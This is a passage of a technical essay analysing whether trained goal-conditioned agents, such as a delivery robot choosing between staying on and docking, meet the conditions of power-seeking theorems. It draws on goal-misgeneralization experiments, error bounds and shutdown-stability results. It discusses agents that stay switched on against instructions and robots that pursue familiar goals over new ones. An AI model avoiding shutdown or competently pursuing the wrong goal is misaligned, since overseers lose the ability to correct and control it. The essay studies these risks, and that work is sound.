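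Success rates fall similarly when goals involve new combinations of objects. The best method for arranging cubes succeeded 68% of the time with one cube, 40% with two, 3% with three and never with four. In the training recordings, the arm moved randomly chosen cubes one at a time, so the longer test tasks required new sequences of familiar moves. Longer tasks also allow more errors, so we can't attribute the whole decline to unfamiliar goals. These are baseline results from 2024, and newer methods may do better.

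Like the results for goal codes, these figures measure only success. They give at most an upper bound on δ, because a robot that fails to cross a maze is still switched on.

### Gaps in the data can bias the choice

Poor coverage can also bias an agent toward overestimating actions missing from its training data. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, trained a forward-backward agent to steer a ball through a maze after removing every leftward action from the data. The agent overestimated the value of the actions it had never seen and reached neither of two goals, although the remaining data contained enough information to reach both. A version that lowered the estimated value of unseen actions reached both goals. More generally, the original agent's value estimates rose as the dataset got smaller or worse, even though it performed poorly.

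Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that such agents can also learn to predict negative numbers of future visits, which are impossible. They attribute this to unseen actions and to networks too limited to represent so many tasks. According to Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, the goal code for a new task may also send the policy into states that the data barely cover, where its value estimates are systematically wrong.

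The effect on the power-seeking count depends on whether the poorly covered actions lead to A or B. Suppose the robot's logs contain almost no examples of switching off. An agent that overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions could then switch off under goals that have nothing to do with docking, which produces errors toward A. The correction that Jeen and colleagues tested could instead make the robot avoid switching off even when told to. The same gap in the data could weaken or strengthen the majority for B, depending on the training method.

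### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that overestimates the value of strange actions often just performs badly, but an agent can also skillfully pursue the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. The best-known example is from CoinRun, a platform game that Lauro Langosco and colleagues used in 2022. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correct, because the agent received it only for collecting the coin. But in training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end. In Krakovna and Kramar's terms, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible goals.

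Langosco and colleagues distinguished this *goal misgeneralization* from *capability misgeneralization*, in which the agent loses its competence. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the distinction to agents that propose their own targets. Its remedy is to train part of the agent to judge whether a target is feasible. Better judgement reduces both kinds of failure because the agent can reject a bad target before acting on it.

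Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that ordinary training can permit goal misgeneralization. Their example is a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. If total reward in each maze is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in at most a share ε of training mazes (this ε is unrelated to the output error), a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most ε on average. Training that stops at some policy within ε of the best average reward may therefore stop at this one, though the theorem doesn't show that it will. Training can exclude this policy if an adversary chooses the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best policy. In the experiments, methods that approximate this were more robust, though not completely.

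The CoinRun agent and the mouse had no goal input. The equivalent failure in a goal-conditioned agent is to pursue a familiar goal when given an unfamiliar one. There are now many examples of this in robot models that take a written instruction as their goal.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tested three such models on new but feasible instructions in simulated scenes from their training. The models had learned a different task in each scene.

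| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the old training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In most cases, the scene was enough to trigger the training task. With no instruction, π0.5 completed the training task 51.7% of the time on average. In a group of tasks that shared a scene and differed only in their instructions, the rate fell to about 10%. Removing the training task's object from a set of scenes raised average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40%.

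In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked at what the robot did when it failed. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials with the π0.5 model and labelled each response. The robot followed behaviour from its training in 69% of trials, usually the original task (52%) and sometimes another one (15%). It followed the changed requirement at least approximately in 27% and moved incoherently in 4%. A second model, GR00T-N1.7, followed familiar behaviour in 73%. The researchers designed these trials to expose failures, so the percentages don't apply to unfamiliar goals in general.

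When Chen and colleagues moved a target by 10 centimetres, the robot used its camera to adjust its reach. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, it still adjusted for the shift, but in all nine trials it reached for whichever object was now in the familiar place. It did this even though it had the skill to pick up the right object.

Some of these errors seem to begin with how the model represents the instruction. In 45 trials, π0.5 responded to a new instruction by doing a different task that it had been trained on. Chen and colleagues compared the model's internal representation of the new instruction with its representations of ten familiar ones. In 34 of the trials, the closest match was the instruction for the task the model carried out. When they compared only the wording, this was true in just 22. This resembles the case where an encoder gives two goals nearly the same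 code, except that here one of the goals is new.

More data of the same kind helped little. As Chen and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of the original set to all of it, success under exchanged positions or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks. Training on scenes where the same instruction required different actions raised π0.5's average success with exchanged objects from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, it raised success with objects in unseen positions from 3 trials in 40 to 35, with the same number of demonstrations.

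### What the two failures do to δ

If the network responds incoherently, the robot can end up almost anywhere, so the effect depends on where it tends to go when it has no workable plan. If the network instead competently pursues a familiar goal, the result is predictable. An unfamiliar delivery always fails if the network treats it as a dock, and still counts for B if the network treats it as another delivery.

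The table is again for the robot that handles its 40 trained goals correctly. The last column shows the number of required swaps from every goal that the robot sends to A.

| Response to the 60 unfamiliar deliveries | Goals favouring A | Goals favouring B | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers to a familiar address | 10 | 90 | 0% |
| Wanders, and docks half the time | 10 | 30 (and 60 ties) | 67% |
| Treats 15 as docks and 45 as familiar deliveries | 25 | 75 | 67% |
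| Treats all 60 as docks | 70 | 30 | 95% |

In the third row, the network matches unfamiliar goals to familiar ones in the proportion it trained on, ten docks to 30 deliveries. The count is then three to one, the same as when we left the unfamiliar goals out. This assumes that a given address always triggers the same familiar goal. If the robot instead picked one of its 40 familiar goals at random on each attempt, it would dock only a quarter of the time under any unfamiliar goal. All 60 unfamiliar goals would then favour B, and δ would be zero.

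As a rough illustration, suppose the robot followed familiar behaviour for about 41 of the unfamiliar deliveries and stayed on for the rest. That is 69%, the share that Chen and colleagues found for π0.5. If the familiar behaviour were always docking, 51 goals would favour A and 49 would favour B, so B would narrowly lose its majority. If it were always another delivery, the count would stay at 90 to 10. We therefore learn little from how often the network substitutes a familiar goal unless we also know which goal it substitutes.

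The results of Fang and colleagues suggest that the robot's response to a new instruction may depend on which room it starts in. If the robot only ever practised docking in the lobby, a new instruction given there may send it to a dock, while the same instruction given in the mail room may trigger a delivery. The swap would then fail from one starting point and work from the other, and a test from only one of them would miss the difference.

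If designers train a robot mostly on useful work and seldom on switching off, shutdown may itself be the unfamiliar goal. A robot told to go to a dock might make a familiar delivery instead. Such errors enlarge B's majority, and if all ten dock goals failed, the robot would stay on under all 100 goals. But it would do so because it had failed to follow an instruction, not because staying on serves more goals.

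## What happens when the agent cannot carry out some goals?

An agent can train on a goal and encode it correctly but still lack the skill to carry it out. The delivery robot might encode the location of delivery 37 correctly but run out of battery on the way, so redirecting it from a dock to that delivery would fail.

Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge to examine agents with limited skill. In this game, the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first level has 24 rooms, and the first room contains a single key, which the player needs to get out. They ask which agents leave this room, and whether changing an agent's goal can make it leave.

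In the simplest version, a goal assigns a value to each possible screen at step 1,000. A contains the screens that an agent can produce without leaving the first room, and B contains the screens it can produce only by leaving. An agent that leaves and comes back may end on a screen in A, so the probability of a B screen can understate the probability of leaving. This error is harmless because it never overstates that probability.

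### Which steps have proofs?

The analysis covers five cases, and only the first two have proofs.

| Agent | Goals | Conclusion | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximiser | Any value for any final screen | Large n | Proof, but no count of the screens |
| Exact maximiser | A weight for each of the four items | n = 3 | Proof for positive weights |
| DQN | Item weights | No swap makes it leave | Inference from a published score |
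| Learner that can explore four rooms | Distinct positive item weights | n = 1 | Informal argument |
| Go-Explore | Item weights | More retargetable still | Judgement, without a test |

In the first case, n is the number of B screens divided by the number of A screens, rounded down. Turner and Tadepalli argue that B is far larger because leaving the room makes many more combinations of rooms, items and points possible, but they don't estimate the ratio.

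In the second case, the reward adds up fixed weights for the items the agent holds at the end, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. The sword, torch and amulet can each take the key's place, so n = 3. The proposition is stated for all weights, but the last line of its proof holds only for positive ones. For positive weights, the bound is also very loose, because the agent can hold a key and a sword together, which is always worth more than the key alone. An exact maximiser would therefore leave the room under every such goal, so there would be no goals to redirect.

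No real agent can find the exact maximum by searching every sequence of actions. With five possible actions at each of 1,000 steps, there are about 10^699 sequences. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), even UCT, a planning method that samples promising sequences, scores zero on this game because there are too many states to explore.

The other three cases concern learning algorithms. DQN, an early method for training neural networks to play Atari games, mostly takes the action that looks best and sometimes acts at random. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how the agent must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to reach the key. DQN still scored zero after 200 million frames of training.

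Turner and Tadepalli infer that DQN never picked up the key. If so, its reward would be zero throughout training whatever the items were worth, so changing the weights could not change what it learned. The inference is reasonable, but "DQN never leaves the first room" is slightly too strong for this family of algorithms. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) found that a variant of DQN saw two rooms in 50 million frames of training, though its learned policy may not reliably reach the second.

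With a bonus for unfamiliar screens, the same variant learned to travel through 15 rooms. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N estimates how often the agent has seen similar screens. A new screen earned 0.5, and one seen 100 times earned 0.005. The bonus is the same under every goal, so it encourages the agent to leave the room whatever the items are worth. We can't conclude that an agent is retargetable just because it leaves.

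The four-room case assumes a learner that can explore the first room and the three rooms to its right, which contain a sword. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if the learner stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two weights would make it go for the sword. As in the second case, they overlook that the agent can hold both items. Their argument does work for a learner that settles for one item.

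Go-Explore can reach much more of the game. It keeps an archive of places it has visited, returns to one of them, and only then explores further (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020, *First return, then explore*). Its average score was 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. When also given information such as room numbers and coordinates, it averaged 1,731,645. Because these scores are for the game's standard reward, they show how far Go-Explore can get, but not whether it would go elsewhere if the item weights changed.

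### How limited reach lowers n

Suppose an agent can bring back only one item and chooses the most valuable one it can reach. There are 24 ways to assign four distinct positive weights to the four items, and we can count how many of these keep the agent in the first room.

| Items within reach | Goals that keep it in the room | Goals that make it leave | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 24 | 0 | 0 |
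| Key and sword | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Key, sword and torch | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| All four | 6 | 18 | 3 |

The relevant multiplicity, n, is therefore the number of copies of A that the agent can reach. A larger environment doesn't increase n if the agent can't reach the extra outcomes.

This works over the whole orbit because each goal ranks all the items, so an agent that can't reach the torch goes for the next best item. A target-state goal has no next best outcome. Suppose the delivery robot's battery lets it reach only 45 of its 90 addresses. As with untrained goals, removing the other 45 from Θ lowers n, here from 9 to 4. If those goals stay in Θ, the result depends on how the robot fails. If it sets out, runs out of battery and switches off, 55 goals favour A and 45 favour B. If it recognises that the trip is too long and waits with its power on, 90 goals still favour B and 10 favour A.

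### When the policy ignores its goal

We can model these failures by mixing a perfect policy with a fallback behaviour. With probability κ, the agent ignores its goal and follows the fallback. Otherwise, it carries out the goal perfectly. (This κ is unrelated to the minimum margin in the earlier bound on average error.) If the fallback leads to A with probability q and to B with probability 1 − q, then

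margin for a goal whose target is in B = 1 − 2qκ

margin for a goal whose target is in A = 2(1 − q)κ − 1

This example has five target-state goals, one in A and four in B. The table compares a fallback that always ends in A (q = 1) with one that picks uniformly among the five outcomes (q = 0.2). The chance of ending in B is an average over the five goals.

| κ | Goals favouring B, fallback to A | Chance of B, fallback to A | Goals favouring B, random fallback | Chance of B, random fallback |
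|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% | 4 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 48% | 4 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 32% | 4 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 24% | 5 | 80% |

If the agent always falls back to A, all four B-goals flip together once κ passes 1/2. A larger B does not prevent this, because the same failure affects every goal in it. The number of goals favouring B also does not show the shift towards A before that point. At κ = 0.4, four of the five goals still favour B, although the agent already ends up in A more than half the time across all five goals.

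With the random fallback, the B-goals never flip. The single A-goal flips to B once κ passes 0.625, because a random choice among the five outcomes usually lands in B. The number of goals that favor B then rises from four to all five, but only because the agent has become worse at reaching A when told to. Overall, it is no more likely to end up in B.

In a test of a real system, an agent that stays on under all five goals, including the goal of switching off, might have a strong tendency to preserve its options, or it might equally be choosing at random 70% of the time. Theorem A.13 covers this mixture because the random fallback treats all outcomes alike, but it doesn't cover the fallback to A, which singles out one outcome regardless of its utility.

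### Small errors add up over long plans

The chance of failure usually varies from goal to goal, because longer plans have more steps that can fail. Suppose each step fails with probability 2%, independently of the others, and any failure ends the episode in A. A 50-step plan then succeeds with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a goal that needs 50 steps favours A. The longest plan that succeeds more than half the time has 34 steps.

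Suppose the robot's nine batches of deliveries need 10, 20, ..., 90 steps, and any failure leaves the robot switched off. The ten dock goals always end in A, because a robot that breaks down on its way to a dock is also off.

| Failure rate per step | Longest deliveries that still favour B | Goals favouring A | Goals favouring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 steps | 70 | 30 |
| 1% | 60 steps | 40 | 60 |
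| 0.5% | 90 steps | 10 | 90 |

Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% reverses the majority. Halving it again, to 0.5%, restores the full nine-to-one ratio, although the robot still fails on about 36% of its longest deliveries. In this example, greater skill strengthens the robot's tendency to stay on.

Small failure rates matter much more in Montezuma's Revenge, because *Go-Explore* reports that players need precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards. With a 2% chance of fatal failure at each step, the agent would complete a 300-step sequence about 0.2% of the time. To succeed more than half the time, it would need a failure rate below about 0.23% per step.

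These figures hold only if the agent can never recover from an error. An agent that can correct its mistakes may complete a long plan even if individual steps often go wrong. For example, the action sequences in Go-Explore's archive can fail if the game behaves slightly differently, so Ecoffet and colleagues added a second stage of training. This stage uses the sequences as demonstrations and adds randomness to the game to teach the final policy to cope with disturbances.

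Whether failure leads to A or B also depends on the environment. If a failed delivery leaves the robot stuck in a corridor with its power on, even a plan that cannot succeed ends in B. Long plans reduce B's majority only if failure leads to A.

### Are better algorithms more retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training algorithms will be more retargetable. They reason that a useful algorithm works for many tasks, and so can train agents to reach many different outcomes. For example, they imagine giving an agent a reward of 1 for the initial state of Montezuma's Revenge and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm will train the agent to stay put. If we move the reward to the end of the game, only a very capable algorithm will train the agent to get there. With a less capable one, the agent stays near the start under both rewards, so moving the reward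 fails to retarget it.

An experiment by Ecoffet and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and received a reward only for the specified shelf. Go-Explore's training produced policies that succeeded in 99% of trials for each of the four targets. If we call one shelf A and the other three B, changing the target from A to any shelf in B reliably changes where the arm puts the object. A learner that relied on a novelty bonus never put the object on the target shelf, even after 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore used in its exploration phase. It could not reliably grasp the object, so changing the target had no useful effect.

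*Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) provides a smaller comparison in Montezuma's Revenge itself. Its agents first explored without any reward, then learned to pursue rewards chosen afterwards. The new method visited only slightly more rooms than RND, an established exploration method, but coped better with changed rewards. It failed in two runs out of five, while RND failed in all five. In the paper's example of a failure, the agent should have crossed one room but first detoured to another for an extra key. Such an agent has still left the first room, so this kind of failure wouldn't change the count of goals that favour leaving.

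Both experiments support the idea that better exploration makes a training process easier to redirect, but they don't show that a capable trained policy is easy to redirect. If a policy has no goal input and was trained to reach one shelf, redirecting it to another requires training it again. One version of Go-Explore includes a goal-conditioned policy, which it uses to return to places in its archive.

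Skill isn't necessary for retargetability either, since an agent that picks outcomes at random also meets the condition when B is larger. The claim is more plausible if we restrict it to agents whose choices depend on their goals, and take it to mean that more skilled agents can reach more outcomes.

Even then, greater skill can raise or lower the number of goals that favour B, depending partly on where the agent ends up by default. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that does nothing stays in the first room, which is in A, so reaching B takes skill. By contrast, a robot that stays on unless it drives to a dock needs skill to leave B. If it is incompetent, it remains in B under all 100 goals, and learning to dock when asked reduces the count to 90.

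In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because agents of the time could not learn the complex behaviour needed to stay active against their designers' wishes. Turner also wrote in his dissertation that there was no present danger of an AI takeover. Both judgements were about the agents of 2022, and the argument about capability implies that they would not hold indefinitely. Lack of skill is no longer always what prevents redirection. In the 2026 trials by Chen and colleagues, robots that could pick up the right object still reached for whichever one was in the familiar place.

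## What error bound on the network would be enough?

We have to run the network on its goals to find a swap failure rate or an output error. Theorems about learned agents usually bound a different quantity, the value shortfall s(g), which is how much less value the trained policy achieves for goal g than the best possible policy does. If a bound on s(g) could guarantee a majority of goals for B, we could apply the power-seeking result to a network without trying every swap.

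Imperfect training leaves errors in the network's predictions about the future, and these errors cause a shortfall on each goal. A small enough shortfall limits how often the policy can end up in A. We would then count the goals for which that limit is low enough. Getting from the shortfall to the count takes only a few lines of algebra, but bounding the shortfall is much harder.

### From a shortfall to a choice

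Suppose every run ends in A or B. Let V_A(g) be the value of the best plan through A and V_B(g) that of the best plan through B, so that the value gap is Δ(g) = V_B(g) − V_A(g). Take a goal for which B is better, so Δ(g) is positive. Runs that end in A are worth at most V_A(g) and runs that end in B at most V_B(g), which means that the policy's value is at most

p(A | g) × V_A(g) + p(B | g) × V_B(g) = V_B(g) − p(A | g) × Δ(g)

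The best possible value is V_B(g), so the policy falls short of it by at least p(A | g) × Δ(g). Rearranging gives

p(A | g) ≤ s(g) / Δ(g)

If the shortfall is less than half the gap, the policy ends up in A less than half the time and therefore favours B.

For example, let a completed delivery be worth 1 and switching off be worth 0, with no discounting. A robot that delivers in 70% of runs and docks in the other 30% has a shortfall of 0.3 and a gap of 1, so the bound on how often it docks is 30%, which is exact. A robot that always goes to the wrong address never docks, but its shortfall is 1, so the bound is 100%. Value alone doesn't distinguish failures that leave the robot on from failures that switch it off, so the bound has to count every failure as a possible shutdown.

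The derivation also assumes that the agent's actions determine the ending. If chance plays a part, A and B should stand for options the agent chooses between, such as taking the shutdown action or not taking it, so that a random breakdown doesn't count as choosing A.

A simpler bound is enough when only one decision matters. A network that estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate will choose an action in B if every estimate differs from the true optimal value by less than Δ(g)/2. Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown setting is an example, since only the next action counts.

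### From one goal to a majority

Suppose there are n times as many goals for which B is better (B-goals) as goals for which A is better (A-goals). Let q be the share of B-goals that lack the guarantee because their shortfall is at least half the gap. Even if the policy favours A on all of those goals and all the A-goals, it still favours B on most goals when q is below (n − 1)/(2n), the same limit we found earlier for swaps tried only on the dock goals. For the robot with ten docks and 90 deliveries, up to 39 deliveries can lack the guarantee. To guarantee a ratio of four to one, at most ten can lack it.

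We may know only u, the average of s(g)/Δ(g) over the B-goals. The ratio can reach 1/2 for at most a share 2u of these goals, so B keeps its majority if u is below (n − 1)/(4n), which is 0.125 at n = 2, 0.19 at n = 4 and 0.22 at n = 9. The limit doubles if we require only that the robot end up in B more than half the time when all goals are equally likely, because u also bounds the average probability of ending in A for the B-goals.

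### Distant goals have small gaps

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step once it has reached its target. For a delivery k steps away, the best plan is worth γ^k/(1 − γ), while docking is worth nothing. The gap is therefore γ^k times what it would be if the robot were already at its target. With γ = 0.99, γ^k is 0.90 at 10 steps, 0.37 at 100 steps and 0.007 at 500 steps.

The true shortfall also shrinks with distance, since the robot can't lose more than the goal is worth. But the theorems bound the shortfall by a constant times some general measure of error, and that product doesn't shrink. Similarly, a fixed error in value estimates matters more when the goal is farther away. At 500 steps, the gap between delivering and docking is 0.66 on a scale that runs up to 100, so underestimating delivering by 0.33 and overestimating docking by 0.33 makes them look equally good. The same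 errors would be harmless for a delivery ten steps away, where the gap is 90.

### Published bounds on the shortfall

In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) considered an agent that has learned several policies and then receives a new reward function. They write the reward for each step as φ·w, where φ is a list of the step's features and w is a list of weights that specifies the task. For each stored policy, the agent learns the discounted total of each feature that the policy will collect. These totals are the policy's successor features, and multiplying them by a new w gives the policy's value on the new task without further training.

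To act, the agent takes whichever action has the highest estimated value under any stored policy. Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. If the estimates are exact, the agent does at least as well as every stored policy, and it can beat them all by switching between them. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, it loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

relative to the best stored policy. (Here and in the bounds that follow, ε is whichever prediction error the theorem uses, not the output error from earlier.) Barreto and colleagues point out that the standard result for a single policy has the same penalty.

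The best stored policy may be far from optimal for a new goal. Di Ventura and colleagues bound the shortfall from the optimum by the sum of two terms. The first is 2/(1 − γ) times the largest size of the features φ, times the distance between the new task's weights and those of the nearest stored task. The second is 2/(1 − γ) times the part of the reward that the features can't express.

The distance term is useless for target-state goals. Suppose the robot has one feature for each of its 100 targets, so the weights for a goal are a single 1 and 99 zeros. Any two such lists are √2 apart. With γ = 0.99, the distance term is 283 for every goal that lacks its own stored policy, although no goal is worth more than 100. The term is just as large when the new target is right next to one that has a stored policy.

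Di Ventura and colleagues state their remaining term, for errors in the learned successor features, without the factor 2/(1 − γ), which the bound needs. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 2ε at each step and doing nothing gives none. Skipping one press loses only 2ε, so value estimates for the two actions that are off by slightly more than ε in opposite directions can stop the agent from ever pressing. It then loses 2ε at every step, for a discounted total of 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε when γ = 0.99.

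For forward-backward representations, which predict how often a policy will visit each state, *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* gives a bound of

s(g) ≤ 3ε × (largest absolute reward) / (1 − γ)

The network predicts the number of visits to each state divided by that state's share of the training data, and ε is the average absolute error of these predictions over that data. The shares cancel in the average, so ε equals the absolute error in the predicted number of visits, summed over all states. This bound must hold from every starting state and action, for the code of the goal in question. Di Ventura and colleagues separate the error due to the code's limited length from the error due to imperfect learning. The main constant in their version is 3/(1 − γ) + 1, or 301 at γ = 0.99.

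*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for successor features with a task code z. The bound is 3‖z‖/(1 − γ) times the worst error in the predicted features, where ‖z‖ is the size of the code. It has no term for rewards that the features can't express.

### Bounds from approximate symmetry

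A different kind of theorem compares two environments, or two states, that behave almost alike. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of states, actions and rewards. An MDP homomorphism is a map that merges or relabels states and actions while preserving rewards and transition probabilities. In a perfectly symmetric building, a goal swap is an MDP homomorphism because it turns the task "go to dock 4" into "go to delivery 37".

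Real buildings are only roughly symmetric. Suppose that, after relabelling, rewards between 0 and 1 still differ by up to ε_R, and the probability of any set of next states differs by up to ε_P. Values span at most 1/(1 − γ), so one step contributes at most ε_R + γε_P/(1 − γ) to the difference in value. Adding this up over time gives a total difference of at most

x = (ε_R + γε_P / (1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)

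Suppose the network is equivariant, so it handles the swapped goal exactly as it handles the original, with the labels changed. Then its shortfall on the swapped goal, from the relabelled starting point, is at most s(g) + 2x, because the best possible value can rise by at most x and the policy's own value can fall by at most x.

With this bound, one measured shortfall would cover every goal the swaps can reach, but the bound tolerates very little asymmetry. With γ = 0.99, identical rewards and transition probabilities that differ by 0.1%, 2x is 19.8, while half the gap for a delivery 100 steps away is only 18.3.

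Bisimulation metrics measure similarity between states instead of between whole environments. The distance between two states is

d(s₁, s₂) = largest value over actions of [c_R × difference in reward + c_T × W]

where c_R and c_T are positive weights that add up to 1. W compares where the action leads from each state. It is the least average distance, measured by d itself, over which we would have to move probability to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other. The definition is recursive, so two states are close only if everything that follows from them is also close.

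The optimal values of two states differ by at most a constant times the distance d between the states. When c_T = γ, the constant is 1/(1 − γ), which follows by induction on plan length. If the bound holds for plans of a certain length, then for plans one step longer, the values differ by at most the difference in reward plus γ times the average later difference. The second term is at most γW/(1 − γ) and the sum is at most d/(1 − γ), so the bound also holds for the longer plans.

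This table collects the bounds, with rewards between 0 and 1 where that matters.

| Setting | Bound | Factor at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features, against the best stored policy | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 200 |
| Forward-backward representation | 3ε/(1 − γ) | 300 |
| Successor features with a task code | 3‖z‖ε/(1 − γ) | 300 × the size of the code |
| Relabelled environment, mismatch in rewards | 2ε_R/(1 − γ) | 200 |
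| Relabelled environment, mismatch in transitions | 2γε_P/(1 − γ)² | 19,800 |
| Bisimulation, difference in optimal value only | d/(1 − γ) | 100 |

### Are these bounds informative?

For a delivery k steps away, the shortfall must be below half of γ^k/(1 − γ). The forward-backward bound on the shortfall has the same factor 1/(1 − γ), which cancels and leaves the condition ε < γ^k/6. When γ = 0.99, the discounted visits along any run add up to 100, so we can also express the permitted error as a share of that total.

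| Steps to the target | Value gap | Largest permitted error in visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.15 | 0.15% |
| 100 | 37 | 0.061 | 0.061% |
| 500 | 0.66 | 0.0011 | 0.0011% |

For the delivery 100 steps away, assigning about 0.03 of the 100 visits to the wrong state reaches the maximum allowed error, because the mistake counts twice, once at the state where the visits are missing and once at the state where they wrongly appear. A neural network is very unlikely to predict its own future visits this precisely from every starting point, so in practice the bound guarantees nothing about distant goals.

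A different discount factor would help only a little. Under the bound of Barreto and colleagues, if the agent has stored an optimal policy for a goal k steps away, the permitted error in its value estimates is γ^k(1 − γ)/4 as a share of the largest possible value. Raising γ increases γ^k but reduces 1 − γ, and the permitted error is largest at γ = k/(k + 1). Even then it is only about 0.09/k, which is 0.09% for a goal 100 steps away and 0.02% for one 500 steps away.

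The network may still act well when the bounds are too loose to guarantee it, because the bounds assume that errors push the policy in the worst direction at every step. If every value estimate were half the correct value, the robot would still act perfectly, because halving them all doesn't change which action is best. But some estimates would be off by 50, so the bound would allow a loss of 10,000, when the robot can lose at most 100.

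Longer codes don't reliably shrink the errors either. Di Ventura and colleagues computed every term of their bounds in a four-room grid with 104 states and γ = 0.95. As the codes got longer, the forward-backward method lost less from compressing the environment but made larger errors in generalizing across tasks. Methods that avoided one kind of error had more of another, and total errors stayed similar in size.

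### Why a low average loss is not enough

Suppose 45 of the robot's deliveries are 10 steps away and the other 45 are 500 steps away. The robot makes all the near ones and docks when asked for a distant one. The distant deliveries are worth so little after discounting that it still achieves 99.3% of the best possible average value over its 90 deliveries. But 55 of its 100 goals now favour A. Although the average shortfall is tiny, the average *ratio* of shortfall to gap is 0.5, far above the limit of 0.22.

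Benchmark scores are averages of this kind. Touati and colleagues report that forward-backward agents reached 85% of the score of agents trained separately for each task on the same data. We can't take this to mean an average ratio of 0.15, because the figure compares the agent with another trained agent instead of the best policy, and it doesn't show how the losses are spread over goals or how large each goal's gap is. If the average ratio were 0.15, at most 30% of B-goals could lack the guarantee, which would be enough at n = 4 but not at n = 2.

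The training loss is even further from the bound we need. In the forward-backward method, it averages squared errors over recorded transitions, recorded target states and randomly drawn codes, but the theorem needs the error for the code of a particular goal, from every start. A random code may be very different from the code for delivery 37, so the network can do well on most codes and badly on the ones people use. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* suggests partly remedying this by drawing codes from the rewards one expects to meet, if these are known in advance. It also notes that the loss can't be observed during training, so a developer couldn't read ε from it anyway.

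A network can also learn the goals well and still be wrong about how to reach them. Sun and colleagues compared agents that saw exact positions with agents that saw images, on a task where a simulated walker had to stand. For both, the estimated rewards rose with the true return of recorded runs. The estimated values tracked the returns closely for the agent with exact positions, but much less closely for the standard agent with images. Since Δ(g) is a difference between values, accurate rewards alone wouldn't ensure the right choice between A and B.

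The share q covers every B-goal in the orbit, including those outside training, so a robot trained on only 30 of its 90 deliveries would also need the guarantee for at least 21 unfamiliar ones. In Di Ventura and colleagues' analysis, the approximation error of forward-backward agents grows for rewards far from those in training, so an error measured on familiar goals would probably underestimate the error on unfamiliar ones.

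We need a bound on the share of B-goals, over the whole orbit, whose shortfall is at least half the gap. The published theorems don't provide this directly because they bound the shortfall for one goal at a time, but we can get such a bound by sampling. If we draw 100 B-goals at random, without regard to training, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sampling error) implies with 95% confidence that the true share of such goals is at most 12.3 percentage points above the share in the sample. Up to 32 of them in the sample would be acceptable for n = 9, and up to 12 for n = 2. But anyone who can run the network on 100 sampled goals can directly observe whether it ends up in A, so they don't need to measure the shortfall.

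### When does an agent that accepts shutdown keep doing so?

One group of theorems links near-optimality directly to shutdown. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, start with an agent that shuts down in one environment and ask whether it will also shut down in a slightly different one. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave, and they count an agent as safe if it eventually enters that set.

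Their first case covers agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. A policy is ε-optimal if its shortfall is below ε from every state. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average, wherever it starts. This condition resembles the shortfall-to-gap argument in reverse, since it requires that staying on create a shortfall too large for the policy to be ε-optimal.

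To compare two environments, Gunter and colleagues extend the bisimulation distance to pairs of states from different environments. They measure how far each state in either environment is from the closest state in the other, and take the largest of these distances as the distance between the environments (a Hausdorff distance). Theorem 5.7 states that, for any (N, ε)-safe environment, there is some δ > 0 such that any other environment is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if it is less than δ away and its safe states are all more than √δ away from its other states. (This δ is a distance, not the swap failure rate.) So if every near-optimal robot docks within 20 steps on average, then in a similar enough building every robot that meets a stricter standard of optimality will dock within 21 steps on average.

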